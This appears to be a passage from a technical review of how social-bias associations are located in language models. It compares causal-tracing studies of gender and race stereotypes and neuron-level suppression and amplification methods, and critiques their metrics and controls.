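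The control shows that the MLPs are necessary, but it disables everything they do, not just their handling of gender. The MLPs may also identify "nurse" as a word for a person, or combine the tokens of an occupation name that spans several. If either step failed, the pronoun preference could disappear even if the link to "she" were stored elsewhere.

### Separating stereotype from meaning

The gap between "he" and "she" reflects both stereotypical and definitional gender, so tracing its size will highlight sites that carry either kind.

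Limisiewicz and colleagues separated the two with their regression on people's ratings of professions:

$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0$$

Here $y = P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})$, which is positive when the model gives "he" the higher probability. The ratings $x_s$ and $x_f$ give the profession's stereotypical and definitional gender (the paper calls the latter "factual"), and $a_s$ and $a_f$ are their coefficients. The constant $b_0$ is the model's lean towards "he" regardless of profession.

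For LLaMA 7B, $a_s$ was 0.235 and $b_0$ was 0.072. "Lifeguard" has a rating of 0 for meaning and 0.6 for stereotype, so the predicted gap is 0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072 = 0.213. The stereotype accounts for 0.141 of this and the general lean for the rest. For one prompt, "The lifeguard laughed because", the model assigned 26% to "he" and 11% to "she", a gap of 0.15.

The regression can separate the signals because the ratings vary partly independently. Lifeguards and nurses are both gender-neutral by definition but have different stereotypes, so comparing such words helps determine $a_s$. Words like "actress" help determine $a_f$. The absolute gap and the bias ratio each give one number per prompt and don't separate meaning from stereotype. To have enough definitional words, Limisiewicz and colleagues put every profession with a meaning rating above 0.25 or below −0.25 in their test set, along with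 a fifth of the others.

The method assumes that the two influences are additive. In LLaMA 7B, the ratings explained only about half of the variation in the gap ($R^2$ = 0.494).

### Early and late MLPs in LLaMA

For the tracing, Limisiewicz and colleagues added noise only to the profession tokens. They restored the output of one MLP at a time and refitted the regression for each layer and position. The coefficients for each site show how much of the stereotypical signal and how much of the definitional signal it restores.

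In LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, the regression fitted best at two sites, the MLPs of layers 0 to 5 at the profession and those of layers 18 to 25 at the prompt's last token. The researchers focused on the later site because it appeared to carry less definitional gender. They also expected changes there to generalise better to professions the editing method had not seen.

The boundaries of the late site are approximate. For the LLaMA family, the researchers place it between the 65th and 93rd percentiles of the layers, or about layers 21 to 29 of the 7B model. They edited those layers, although their tracing had pointed to layers 18 to 25. The larger models, with 13, 30 and 65 billion weights, showed similar patterns at similar relative depths.

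The MLPs in the last few layers had weakly negative coefficients, so restoring their activations shifted the pronoun predictions slightly against the stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that these layers counteract the model's bias. A later result supports this, since extending their edit to the last two layers worsened both the bias and the language modelling.

Unlike Cai and colleagues, they found that attention's effects were spread over many layers and positions, with no single region especially important. They interpret this as attention passing on bias from the MLPs. That is plausible, but the results would look much the same if many attention layers each added a little bias of their own.

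### Tracing sentences about gender and race

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, extended the tracing from pronouns to descriptions of social groups. They averaged results over 500 StereoSet sentences in GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers, and traced gender and race separately. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the measure of bias is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the versions with "soft" and "determined", each averaged over all the tokens in the sentence:

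$$D = |\log P(x_{\text{stereo}}) - \log P(x_{\text{anti}})|$$

The researchers added noise to the words that name a group, such as "girls". They found these words automatically by matching the sentences against lists of gender and race terms from Wikidata, an open database.

For gender, restoring the MLPs of layers 0 to 5 at the group word had a much larger effect than restoring attention, with a peak at layer 5. For race, restoring the MLPs had the larger effect over a wider range, from layer 0 to layer 10. The effect of restoring attention changed little from layer to layer.

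In the upper layers, the token just before the description also had a strong effect. In the example, this token is "more", where the model has to predict "soft" or "determined". It has the same role as "because" in a pronoun prompt, so the strong effect is just as unsurprising.

Xu and colleagues explain the early site by how often group words and stereotypical descriptions occur together in the training text. They suggest that low layers memorise such patterns. The tracing fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because it only measures which activations restore the preference.

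| Study | Models | Noise on | Bias measure | Early site | Late site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | All tokens | Absolute gap between "he" and "she" | Low-layer MLPs at the occupation | High-layer attention at the last token |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | LLaMA, 7B to 65B | Profession | Signed gap, split by regression | MLPs of layers 0–5 at the profession (7B) | MLPs of layers 18–25 at the last token (7B) |
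| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Group words | Absolute difference between two sentences | MLPs of layers 0–5 (gender) or 0–10 (race) at the group word | Upper layers at the token before the description |

### What the noise removes

Adding noise to every token removes other information along with the occupation. In "The nurse is crying because", the verb may also suggest a woman. Limisiewicz and colleagues compared 16 prompt endings and found that "yelled", "slept", "was fired" and "was promoted" pushed LLaMA strongly towards "he". The model preferred "he" only slightly after "cried", which they count as a female association because it favours "he" in general. They dropped five of the most masculine endings but kept "cried because".

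This problem mainly affects the late site. In a decoder, the activations at "nurse" cannot contain information from "crying", which comes later in the sentence. Attention at "because" can draw on both words, so restoring it may bring back the gender associations of the verb as well as the noun. When only the profession has noise, the verb stays the same in all three runs and its influence largely cancels out.

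Noise on all tokens can also remove the grammatical cues for a pronoun, making both "he" and "she" less likely. The absolute gap between their probabilities then shrinks even if their ratio is unchanged, so part of the total effects of 0.229 and 0.354 may come from this loss of grammatical information.

Adding noise only to the profession still hides other information along with gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that some of the stereotype remained when the noise's standard deviation was less than three times that of the profession embeddings. Stronger noise could remove too much, including the fact that the subject is a person. The usual setting of three is a compromise between removing too little and removing too much.

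### Why the sign matters

Measuring bias by the absolute gap can make a component that restores a stereotype appear to reduce it. After "The nurse laughed because", LLaMA 7B gives "she" 39% and "he" 4%, a signed gap of −0.35. Suppose noise hides the word "nurse" and leaves only a general lean towards "he", with a gap of +0.07, and restoring one MLP changes this to −0.03. This moves the signed gap 0.10 back towards "she", about a quarter of the 0.42 change that the noise caused. But the absolute gap falls from 0.07 to 0.03, so the indirect effect is negative and the MLP seems to counteract the bias.

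A signed gap also distinguishes a stereotype from a general preference for one pronoun. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for each occupation in ten models. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model prefers "she" for most of the first eleven occupations alphabetically (accountant to cashier), including architects and auditors. An absolute gap would count all of these preferences as bias. In the regression, a preference that applies to every profession goes into $b_0$ and leaves the stereotype coefficient unchanged.

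In the same list, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's most likely answer is "they" for ten of the eleven occupations. Any measure based only on "he" and "she" leaves out that answer, whether the gap is signed or absolute.

### How precisely a window can locate a layer

If a single MLP produced the entire effect, every ten-layer window containing it would show that effect, so a broad band of layers would look important. GPT-J has only 28 layers, so each full window covers more than a third of the network.

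Limisiewicz and colleagues restored one MLP at a time, which avoids this blurring. Their method may miss layers that only matter together, because the noisy outputs of all the neighbouring layers can mask the effect of restoring one. It still found an early site at the profession, which is good evidence that wide windows did not create that site. At the late site, Cai and colleagues found attention most important in both of their models, whereas Limisiewicz and colleagues emphasised the MLPs.

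### Four newer model families

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, fixed several of these problems. Like Xu and colleagues, they used StereoSet sentences with noise on the group word, but they kept the sign of the difference between the two versions, so a preference for the anti-stereotype counted against the total. They averaged over ten samples of noise for each sentence. Their normalised indirect effect is the share of the lost preference that a restoration brings back:

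$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $D$ is the signed average difference in log-probability between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

The table shows the gender results for four base models (models without instruction tuning). The first column of figures is the noise's effect divided by the original preference. The other columns show the recovery from restoring the group word's residual stream after layer 0, only its MLP outputs in the first three layers (four in Qwen2.5), or only its attention outputs in those layers.

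| Model | Preference removed by noise | Recovery: residual stream | Recovery: early MLPs | Recovery: early attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Pythia 1B | 29% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 40% | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

In Llama 3.2 and Pythia, restoring the early MLPs recovers most of the lost preference and restoring attention recovers very little, which matches the earlier finding. In Qwen2.5, restoring attention recovers as much as restoring the MLPs. The two recovered fractions add up to more than 1, so they cannot be separate shares of the same effect. In OLMo 2, restoring either component alone recovers little, although restoring the whole residual stream recovers much more.

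The OLMo result may partly reflect how much noise each restoration removes. Restoring the residual stream at a token removes the noise that entered through the embedding, whereas restoring only the MLP outputs adds clean vectors to a stream that still contains that noise. A small effect therefore doesn't rule out a role for the MLPs, but the tracing in OLMo 2 gives little support for the idea that early MLP layers store the association.

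The results for race are similar, with some differences in degree. In Llama 3.2, early MLPs recovered 0.55 and attention recovered 0.03. The gap was smaller in Pythia, at 0.43 and 0.27. In Qwen2.5, attention recovered slightly more than the MLPs (0.69 against 0.58). Neither component recovered more than 0.11 in OLMo 2.

The first column of the table shows another problem with sentence pairs. Hiding the gender word with noise removed less than half of the preference for the stereotypical sentence in all four models, while for race the noise removed between 54% and 85%. Much of the preference that remained in the gender pairs probably has little to do with gender, because a word like "soft" can be more likely than "determined" whoever the sentence describes. The absolute measure in *BIASEDIT* counts these differences as bias too.

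Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, barely changed these locations. Yahia and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. When they restored the residual stream at the group word after layer 0, recovery differed by at most 0.09 between the two versions. They also restored the base model's activations in the tuned model, and vice versa. At the same site, recovery was within 0.024 of that achieved with the model's own activations. The tracing of base models is therefore likely to be relevant to the tuned versions people use.

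### Two steps of one route

An early site and a late site can be steps in the same pathway. Suppose an early MLP adds gender information at "nurse", attention copies it to "because", and a late MLP uses it to raise the probability of "she". If each step depended entirely on the one before, restoring any one of them would bring back the whole preference. Each would then have an indirect effect equal to the total effect, and the three would add up to three times the total. Two peaks in a tracing study can therefore come from a single stored association, and the higher peak may not be where it is stored.

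A route like this must exist, because only attention can carry information about the nurse to the end of the prompt. The severed-MLP control showed that, in the models Cai and colleagues traced, the MLPs at the occupation word have to process it before attention moves the information. It is still unclear what each step contributes.

As with the word swaps, the early MLPs could link "nurse" to "she" directly or just help to identify the occupation for later weights to use. Restoring them would bring back the pronoun preference in both cases. The early site fits the stereotype ratings well, but the regression cannot distinguish between the two cases because the model's usual preferences return once it can recognise the occupation again, and they follow the ratings wherever the association is stored.

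The role of the late MLPs is equally uncertain. They might store the stereotype and add it to a representation of "nurse" that attention has delivered, or they might only convert existing gender information into a pronoun. If they only did the conversion, they should treat "nurse" and "actress" alike, so the weaker definitional signal that Limisiewicz and colleagues reported at the late site is evidence against the second explanation.

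Their edit of those layers, however, lowered both coefficients in LLaMA 7B, from 0.235 to −0.005 for stereotype and from 0.320 to 0.038 for meaning. The late MLPs may therefore handle both kinds of gender, although the edit could also have removed more than it needed to. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) treats this as a general risk of such edits and proposes a method that reduces the stereotype after "salesperson" while keeping "he" likely after "king".

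Researchers could narrow down the possibilities by restoring the early MLPs at "nurse" while holding the late MLPs at "because" in their corrupted state. If the preference for "she" fully returned, the late MLPs could not be where the association is stored. If it did not, the late MLPs would be a necessary step, but they might only be converting information that the early layers supplied.

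## Finding and switching off individual bias neurons

Causal tracing narrows the location of a stereotype to a layer, or a band of layers, at one token position. That still leaves many candidate neurons, since each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072. Several studies have tried to identify the individual neurons behind a stereotype. Most then suppress those neurons by setting their activations to zero while the model runs, and check whether the bias falls.

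### Integrated gradients on one neuron

The direct way to find a neuron's effect is to switch it off and run the model again. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so testing each one takes that many runs per prompt. Attribution instead estimates the effect from gradients, which measure how fast an output changes when one activation changes slightly.

The gradient at the neuron's normal activation can mislead. If the neuron has already pushed the probability of a word close to its ceiling, a slightly higher activation changes almost nothing. The gradient is then near zero, even though switching the neuron off would change a lot. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by taking the gradient at many points between zero and the normal activation:

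1. Run the model on a prompt and record the neuron's activation, $\bar{w}$.
2. Set the neuron to a small fraction of $\bar{w}$ and compute the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the neuron.
3. Repeat this at larger and larger fractions, up to $\bar{w}$ itself.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by $\bar{w}$.

If $P(d \mid w)$ is the probability of answer $d$ when the neuron has activation $w$, the score is

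$$\text{IG}(w)=\bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(d\mid\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Adding up a rate of change gives the total change, so if only one neuron varies, its exact score is $P(d\mid\bar{w})-P(d\mid 0)$, which is how much the answer's probability would fall if that neuron were set to zero. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together is faster because the same few runs yield all their gradients, but each score then only approximates the effect of its own neuron.

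### From one answer to a gap between two groups

Ordinary integrated gradients explains the probability of a single answer, but bias is a difference between groups. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, therefore attribute the gap between two probabilities. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are words for two groups, such as "female" and "male", their score, integrated gap gradients or IG², is

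$$\text{IG}^2(w)=\bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\big|P(d_1\mid\alpha\bar{w})-P(d_2\mid\alpha\bar{w})\big|}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

For the prompt "The gender of this lonely person is ___", a model might give "female" 28% and "male" 12%, a gap of 0.16. If switching off one neuron would change these to 22% and 18%, a gap of 0.04, the neuron's exact IG² is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

In practice, a sum over a fixed number of steps approximates the integral. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2 and the gap at activation $w$ is $0.04+0.03w^2$, so the gradient is $0.06w$. With four steps, at activations of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the gradients are 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12. Multiplying their average, 0.075, by the activation of 2 gives 0.15. Liu and colleagues use 20 steps, which would give 0.126 here.

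Suppose another neuron raises the probability of both words from 10% to 20%, perhaps because it responds to the word "gender" in the prompt. Ordinary integrated gradients gives it a score of 0.10 for either word, but its IG² is zero. Suppressing this neuron would make the model worse at the task without making it fairer.

Like the absolute gaps in some tracing studies, IG² counts any difference as bias, even one that exists only because one word is more common. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to "Christianity" than to "Islam" after "The religion of this brave person is" and do the same when the adjective is removed.

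### Suppression in BERT, RoBERTa and FairBERTa

Liu and colleagues combined 17 templates, 19 pairs of groups and 600 adjectives to make 193,800 prompts. The pairs cover nine dimensions, including gender, age, religion and occupation, and the adjectives are positive or negative judgements ("smart", "lazier", "rudest"). They tested BERT, the similar model RoBERTa, and FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text that counters stereotypes. They scored only the neurons at the position of the blank and selected those with at least 20% of the highest score.

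This left very few neurons. In BERT the average was 1.09 for gender, 14.57 for ethnicity and under four for every other dimension. Different templates about the same pair and kind of adjective shared most of their neurons (10.97 on average for ethnicity). When the pair or the kind of adjective changed, the overlap dropped to 0.34. The selection therefore doesn't depend much on sentence structure, but the neurons found for one stereotype are of little use for suppressing another.

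The researchers tested the selection by either setting the neurons' activations to zero or doubling them. For gender and negative adjectives in FairBERTa, zeroing reduced the gap by 22.98% and doubling increased it by 29.05%. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons changed the gap very little.

This test confirms that the selected neurons affect the gap, which is unsurprising because the score estimates that effect. Random neurons are an easy comparison because most neurons have little influence on any particular prediction. A harder comparison would have used neurons selected in the same way for a harmless pair of words, such as "tea" and "coffee". More than three-quarters of the gap remained after suppression, so the selected neurons cannot be its only source.

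The advantage of attributing a gap is clearer in the StereoSet results. For comparison, Liu and colleagues used ordinary integrated gradients to find the neurons behind each group word separately, then suppressed all of them.

| Model | Neurons suppressed | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language modelling score | icat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 56.93 | 87.29 | 75.19 |
| BERT | Ordinary integrated gradients | 51.01 | 31.47 | 30.83 |
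| BERT | IG² | 52.78 | 86.64 | 81.82 |
| RoBERTa | None | 62.46 | 91.70 | 68.85 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary integrated gradients | 53.82 | 30.61 | 28.27 |
| RoBERTa | IG² | 57.43 | 91.39 | 77.81 |
| FairBERTa | None | 58.62 | 91.90 | 76.06 |
| FairBERTa | Ordinary integrated gradients | 52.27 | 37.36 | 35.66 |
| FairBERTa | IG² | 53.44 | 91.05 | 84.79 |

Suppressing the neurons selected by ordinary integrated gradients brings the stereotype score closest to 50, but it severely damages language modelling. The language modelling score falls to 31, well below the 50 expected from random ranking, so the models usually ranked the meaningless word above the meaningful one. Suppressing the neurons selected by IG² moved RoBERTa's stereotype score about 40% of the way to 50 and lowered its language modelling score by 0.31 points. The StereoSet results include no run that suppressed random neurons.

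### Why the neurons appear to move

Liu and colleagues also compared where the selected neurons lie. In RoBERTa, the last of the 12 layers contained 36.4% of them and the first two layers only 2.9%. In FairBERTa, the last layer contained 26.4% and the first two layers 26.0%. The average number of selected neurons hardly changed, at 10.35 in RoBERTa and 10.06 in FairBERTa. The researchers conclude that retraining moved the bias neurons to shallow layers instead of reducing their number, and speculate that the neurons' greater distance from the output makes FairBERTa less biased.

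The number of neurons selected is a poor guide to the amount of bias, though, because the cut-off is a percentage of the highest score in the same model. If retraining had halved every neuron's score, the method would have selected the same number.

The bias neurons in RoBERTa are concentrated in the last layers partly because the researchers searched at the blank. The model predicts the missing word there, so late MLPs at that position act on the prediction directly. An early MLP at the word "lonely" could matter just as much, but the search did not cover that position. The late neurons are therefore compatible with the early site that causal tracing found at the occupation word.

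### Stereotypes rewritten as triples

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, treat a stereotype as if it were a fact. They borrow a method for finding "knowledge neurons", an idea that other researchers dispute. The method represents a fact as a triple, such as ⟨Ireland, capital, Dublin⟩, and searches for neurons that raise the probability of the missing item in "The capital of Ireland is ___".

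The researchers converted the stereotypical sentences of CrowS-Pairs into triples of the same form, such as ⟨young people, lack, work ethic⟩. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, proposed the triples, and the researchers checked them by hand. This produced 1,018 relations in nine categories, from 45 about disability to 359 about race. GPT-4o mini then wrote ten prompts for each relation, 10,180 in total, leaving out the group, as in "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic".

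In four versions of BERT, Voria and colleagues identified an average of 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per relation using ordinary integrated gradients, compared with 5 to 88 when they ranked neurons by activation alone. They take this as evidence that models store stereotypes in a few specialised neurons. But the number depends on the cut-off, and neurons that score below it may still contribute.

They then suppressed the neurons for one category at a time and measured perplexity. For a single missing word, perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gives that word. The target prompts came from the same category as the neurons, and the control prompts came from other categories. The last five rows show versions of BERT-large-cased that the researchers fine-tuned for software-engineering tasks.

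| Model | Perplexity ratio, target prompts | Perplexity ratio, control prompts | Neurons suppressed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-cased | 1.93 | 1.30 | 18.44 |
| BERT-base-uncased | 2.34 | 2.03 | 15.22 |
| BERT-large-cased | 1.71 | 1.31 | 15.11 |
| BERT-large-uncased | 1.75 | 1.42 | 12.78 |
| Fine-tuned: incivility | 1.20 | 0.90 | 19.78 |
| Fine-tuned: requirement completion | 1.88 | 1.47 | 15.67 |
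| Fine-tuned: requirement type | 1.13 | 0.83 | 19.44 |
| Fine-tuned: sentiment | 0.97 | 0.69 | 20.00 |
| Fine-tuned: tone | 1.21 | 0.88 | 19.11 |

The paper is inconsistent about what these ratios mean. It describes the values for the four original models as increases of about 70% to 130%, so 1.93 would be the new perplexity divided by the old. But its statistical test indicates that perplexity on target prompts rose for every model and category. If so, an average of 0.97 must mean a 97% increase, not a 3% decrease. The comparison between target and control prompts does not depend on which reading is correct.

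Voria and colleagues conclude that suppression is selective. The target figure is higher than the control figure in every row, but the control figure is always at least two-thirds as large. BERT-base-uncased shows little selectivity, with 2.34 for target prompts and 2.03 for controls. For example, neurons for stereotypes about age seem to matter almost as much when the missing word is a religion or a nationality. Some of these neurons may simply help the model name a group of people.

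The controls are also stereotypes, so they can't show whether suppression spares factual knowledge. A prompt about the capital of Ireland would have tested that. The study also doesn't report suppressing random neurons for comparison. It found that suppressing more neurons did not lead to a larger effect, but this correlation compares only sets of neurons that the method had already selected.

A higher perplexity also doesn't mean the model treats groups more equally. Suppose it gives "young people" a probability of 10% and "old people" 2% in the prompt about work ethic. If suppression halves both, the perplexity of "young people" doubles from 10 to 20, but the model is still five times as likely to name young people as the lazy group. IG² addresses this by scoring the difference between groups, which the triples leave out.

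The researchers tested whether suppression affected unrelated abilities using five software-engineering tasks, such as detecting rude comments and classifying requirements. In the fine-tuned models, accuracy did not change on three of the tasks and rose slightly on the other two. In BERT-large-cased without fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points on sentiment and 40 on tone. That model had not learned these tasks, so the fine-tuned results are better evidence of how suppression affects accuracy.

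### Contrastive neurons in GPT-2

Selecting neurons by activation needs no gradients. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked for neurons in GPT-2 small that are unusually active when a StereoSet sentence contains the stereotypical word. If $a_s$, $a_a$ and $a_r$ are a neuron's activations with the stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and meaningless words, its score is

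$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_s}{a_a}+\frac{a_s}{a_r}\right)$$

A "neuron" here is one of the 768 entries of an MLP's output rather than an intermediate unit. Of the 200 highest-scoring MLP neurons, 33 were in layer 4, the most in any layer. An even spread would put about 17 in each of the 12 layers, so the peak is modest.

D'Souza suppressed the top 100 entries one at a time. On average, this reduced the likelihood of the stereotypical word by 0.03%, and the largest reduction was 0.38%. The word became more likely in 41% of cases. D'Souza's explanation is that many redundant components carry each stereotype, so no single one matters much.

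The results may also reflect how the score works. In a decoder, the three versions of a sentence produce identical activations up to the word that differs. A high score can therefore only come from that word or later ones, and by then the model has already assigned the word its probability. The score identifies entries that respond to reading "soft", which are not necessarily the ones that made "soft" likely. The score is also a ratio, so it becomes very large when the denominator is close to zero, and the highest score was above 700,000.

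In a second experiment, D'Souza trained a classifier to distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads. Removing about 5% of the entries in these outputs, starting with the most useful, reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. D'Souza compared this with removing entries at random. But suppressing the top entries in GPT-2 itself only lowered its stereotype score from 55.97 to 55.85.

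### Fairness Pruning

*Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) also compares activations, but it changes the group named in an unfinished prompt, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". Everything the model writes comes after the group word, so a neuron that responds to the change can affect the continuation.

Their models, Llama 3.2 with 1 or 3 billion weights and the Spanish-focused Salamandra 2B, have gated MLPs. The researchers measure each neuron at the input to the output matrix, after the gate has scaled its activation. For each prompt in a pair they average the activation over all token positions, written $\mu$ below, and then take the absolute difference. The score is the mean over the set $P$ of prompt pairs:

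$$\text{BiasScore}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left|\mu\big(a_p^{(1)}\big)-\mu\big(a_p^{(2)}\big)\right|$$

The two prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens. The English set has 70 pairs on age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion, and the Spanish set has 100. The average score was highest in the final layer for all 30 combinations of model, language and category.

Martra and colleagues then suppressed between 1 and 40 of the top neurons. The table gives their BBQ bias scores for religion in English.

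| Model | Neurons suppressed | Ambiguous questions | Questions with a settled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Suppressing more neurons did not steadily reduce bias. In the smaller model, suppressing five neurons reduced bias on ambiguous questions, but suppressing 40 increased it. The effect on generated text was just as unpredictable. Before the researchers suppressed five neurons for race, the model wrote about a police officer shooting a Black man; afterwards, the officer threatened to search him. With the same five neurons suppressed, however, a story about a Latino family now included neighbours who "started to hate them".

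Martra and colleagues attribute this to their score having no sign. A neuron that makes a hostile continuation more likely after "Muslim" and one that makes it less likely can have the same BiasScore, so suppression removes both. They contrast this with the BERT study by Voria and colleagues, where integrated gradients selected only neurons that raise the probability of the stereotyped group. They also argue that the neurons they found regulate how a model expresses stereotypes rather than store them, because removing the strongest neuron for religion changed very little.

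A more basic limitation of the score is that even a perfectly fair model would have high-scoring neurons, because it needs to distinguish "Christian" from "Muslim" to process the sentence correctly. Suppressing those neurons could affect its answers to questions about religion for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

The size of the effects is also hard to judge. The study reports no test with random neurons, and the smaller Llama answered only 31.1% of all BBQ questions correctly, about the same as guessing among three options. When a model performs this close to chance, removing any 20 neurons might shift its bias score by a point or two.

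Across four suppression experiments, Llama 3.2 1B retained an average of 99.49% of its performance on five tests of general ability, including general knowledge, science questions and predicting ordinary text. The researchers infer that separate circuits handle demographic attributes and general abilities. But these experiments suppressed at most 20 of the model's 131,072 neurons, and suppressing 20 random ones might have done equally little harm.

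### Neurons for feminine, masculine and neutral wording

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) examines whether neurons can control the gender of the wording. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with two sets of sentences in feminine, masculine and neutral versions. The larger set has 8,600 sentences per version, each containing a gendered or neutral term and a matching pronoun.

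The researchers compared each neuron's activation in one kind of sentence with its activation in the other two. Their score combines the difference in average activation (relative to the neuron's usual variation), the proportional difference, and the difference in how often the neuron is active. They assigned a neuron to a category only if the score passed several thresholds and was highest for that category. On the larger set, 47.3% of the selected neurons in Llama and 78.4% in Qwen were in the first six layers.

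They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in a given gender while suppressing the neurons for the other two. With the feminine neurons left on, feminine terms as a share of all words rose by 0.17 percentage points in Qwen and 0.89 in Llama. No change with this method reached one point in any condition. Two existing methods for selecting neurons caused much larger shifts, often in the wrong direction. One reduced the share of neutral terms in Llama by 10.42 points when the target was neutral.

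The figures are small partly because they measure gendered words as a share of all words. If one in ten rewritten sentences gains a gendered word and sentences average 20 words, that share rises by only half a percentage point. The effect appears larger in human ratings. One annotator judged the gender correct in 85% of ordinary rewrites and 99% of those made with suppression, and a second annotator's figures were 87% and 94%. One of them also found that fewer rewrites preserved the meaning with suppression (86%, down from 93%).

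However, small changes in the thresholds could reverse the result. On the smaller set, the chosen settings raised feminine terms by 0.07 points in one test, while nearby settings lowered them by as much as 0.22. You and colleagues compared their selection with rival methods but not with random neurons, so it is unclear whether switching off neurons at random would produce shifts of similar size.

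In the larger set, a sentence is feminine because it contains words like "businesswoman" and "she", so the neurons found there respond to definitional gender. Switching the wording of a sentence from "she" to "they" is useful, but it doesn't show where a model links "nurse" to "she".

### Strengthening neurons instead of suppressing them

Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, instead amplify neurons that help a model recognise bias. They ask the model yes-or-no questions such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?" and use integrated gradients to find the neurons that support the expected answer, here "No". They then multiply those neurons' activations by a constant while the model runs. The method worked with as few as 45 questions.

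The method, which amplifies selected neurons, had the best average rank among eight methods across BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet in all three models tested (1.8 to 2.3). CRISPR, which removes bias neurons, had an average rank of 5.1 to 5.6. Amplifying the same number of random neurons worked much less well, so the choice of neurons mattered. The method also reduced Qwen3 4B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of science questions, from 77.8% to 74.0%, though CRISPR reduced it further.

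In one example from Pan and colleagues, a StereoSet item about an Eritrean man, the model at first gave 84% to a sentence in which he takes food to a homeless shelter and 11% to one in which he is "looking for a car to steal". After amplification, both had about 50%. Pan and colleagues present this as debiasing, and StereoSet does treat an even split as ideal, but the change made the sentence about stealing more than four times as likely.

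### Selecting by activation, gradient or ablation

An activation difference shows that a neuron responds to a change in the text. It takes little compute because it only requires running the model, but it doesn't measure how the neuron affects the output. A gradient score estimates the neuron's effect on a chosen output, and ablation, which means switching the neuron off, measures that effect directly.

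Among these studies, only Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, directly compared activation and gradient selection, and gradient selection reduced bias scores more. Across three models and four languages, suppressing neurons selected by a signed version of IG² reduced BBQ bias scores by 22% to 85%, while suppressing neurons selected for being active mainly in biased text reduced them by 1% to 20%. The 85% reduction was in Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on tests of general knowledge also fell from 53% to 43%. Some of that reduction may not be an improvement, because a damaged model that guesses more often can also have a lower bias score.

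Ablating one neuron at a time can miss neurons with redundant effects. If either of two neurons is enough to make "she" the likely pronoun, switching off one changes nothing, but switching off both removes the preference. Integrated gradients has the same weakness when only one neuron varies, because its exact score equals the effect of switching that neuron off. Patching had already shown in GPT-2 small that neurons' separate effects can add up to far less than their joint effect.

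The selection method also influences which layers look important. Martra and colleagues used raw differences in activation, which favour layers with large activations, and found a peak in the final layer. You and colleagues divided by each neuron's usual variation, which removes that advantage, and found mostly early layers. The two studies also used different texts, so scale may not fully explain the difference, but their results do not necessarily conflict over where a model stores gender.

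| Study | Selection | Comparison neurons | Check on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gradient of a gap | Same number of random neurons, for the gap only | StereoSet language modelling score |
| Voria and colleagues | Gradient of one answer | No random neurons reported | Prompts from other stereotypes, five software-engineering tasks |
| D'Souza | Activation ratio | Random removal, for the attention classifier only | StereoSet language modelling score, for attention only |
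| Martra and colleagues | Activation difference | No random neurons reported | Five tests of language, knowledge and reasoning |
| You and colleagues | Standardised activation difference | Two rival selection methods | Human ratings of meaning |
| Pan and colleagues | Gradient of one answer | Same number of random neurons | Four reasoning tests |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Gradient of a gap | Neurons selected by activation | Knowledge tests in four languages |

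Random controls may be too weak a comparison, because a random sample may contain many neurons that are already close to zero, and suppressing those does almost nothing. A stricter control would use random neurons from the same layers with similar activations, so that suppression removes about as much from the residual stream in both cases.

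## Where associations can be read and where they change the output

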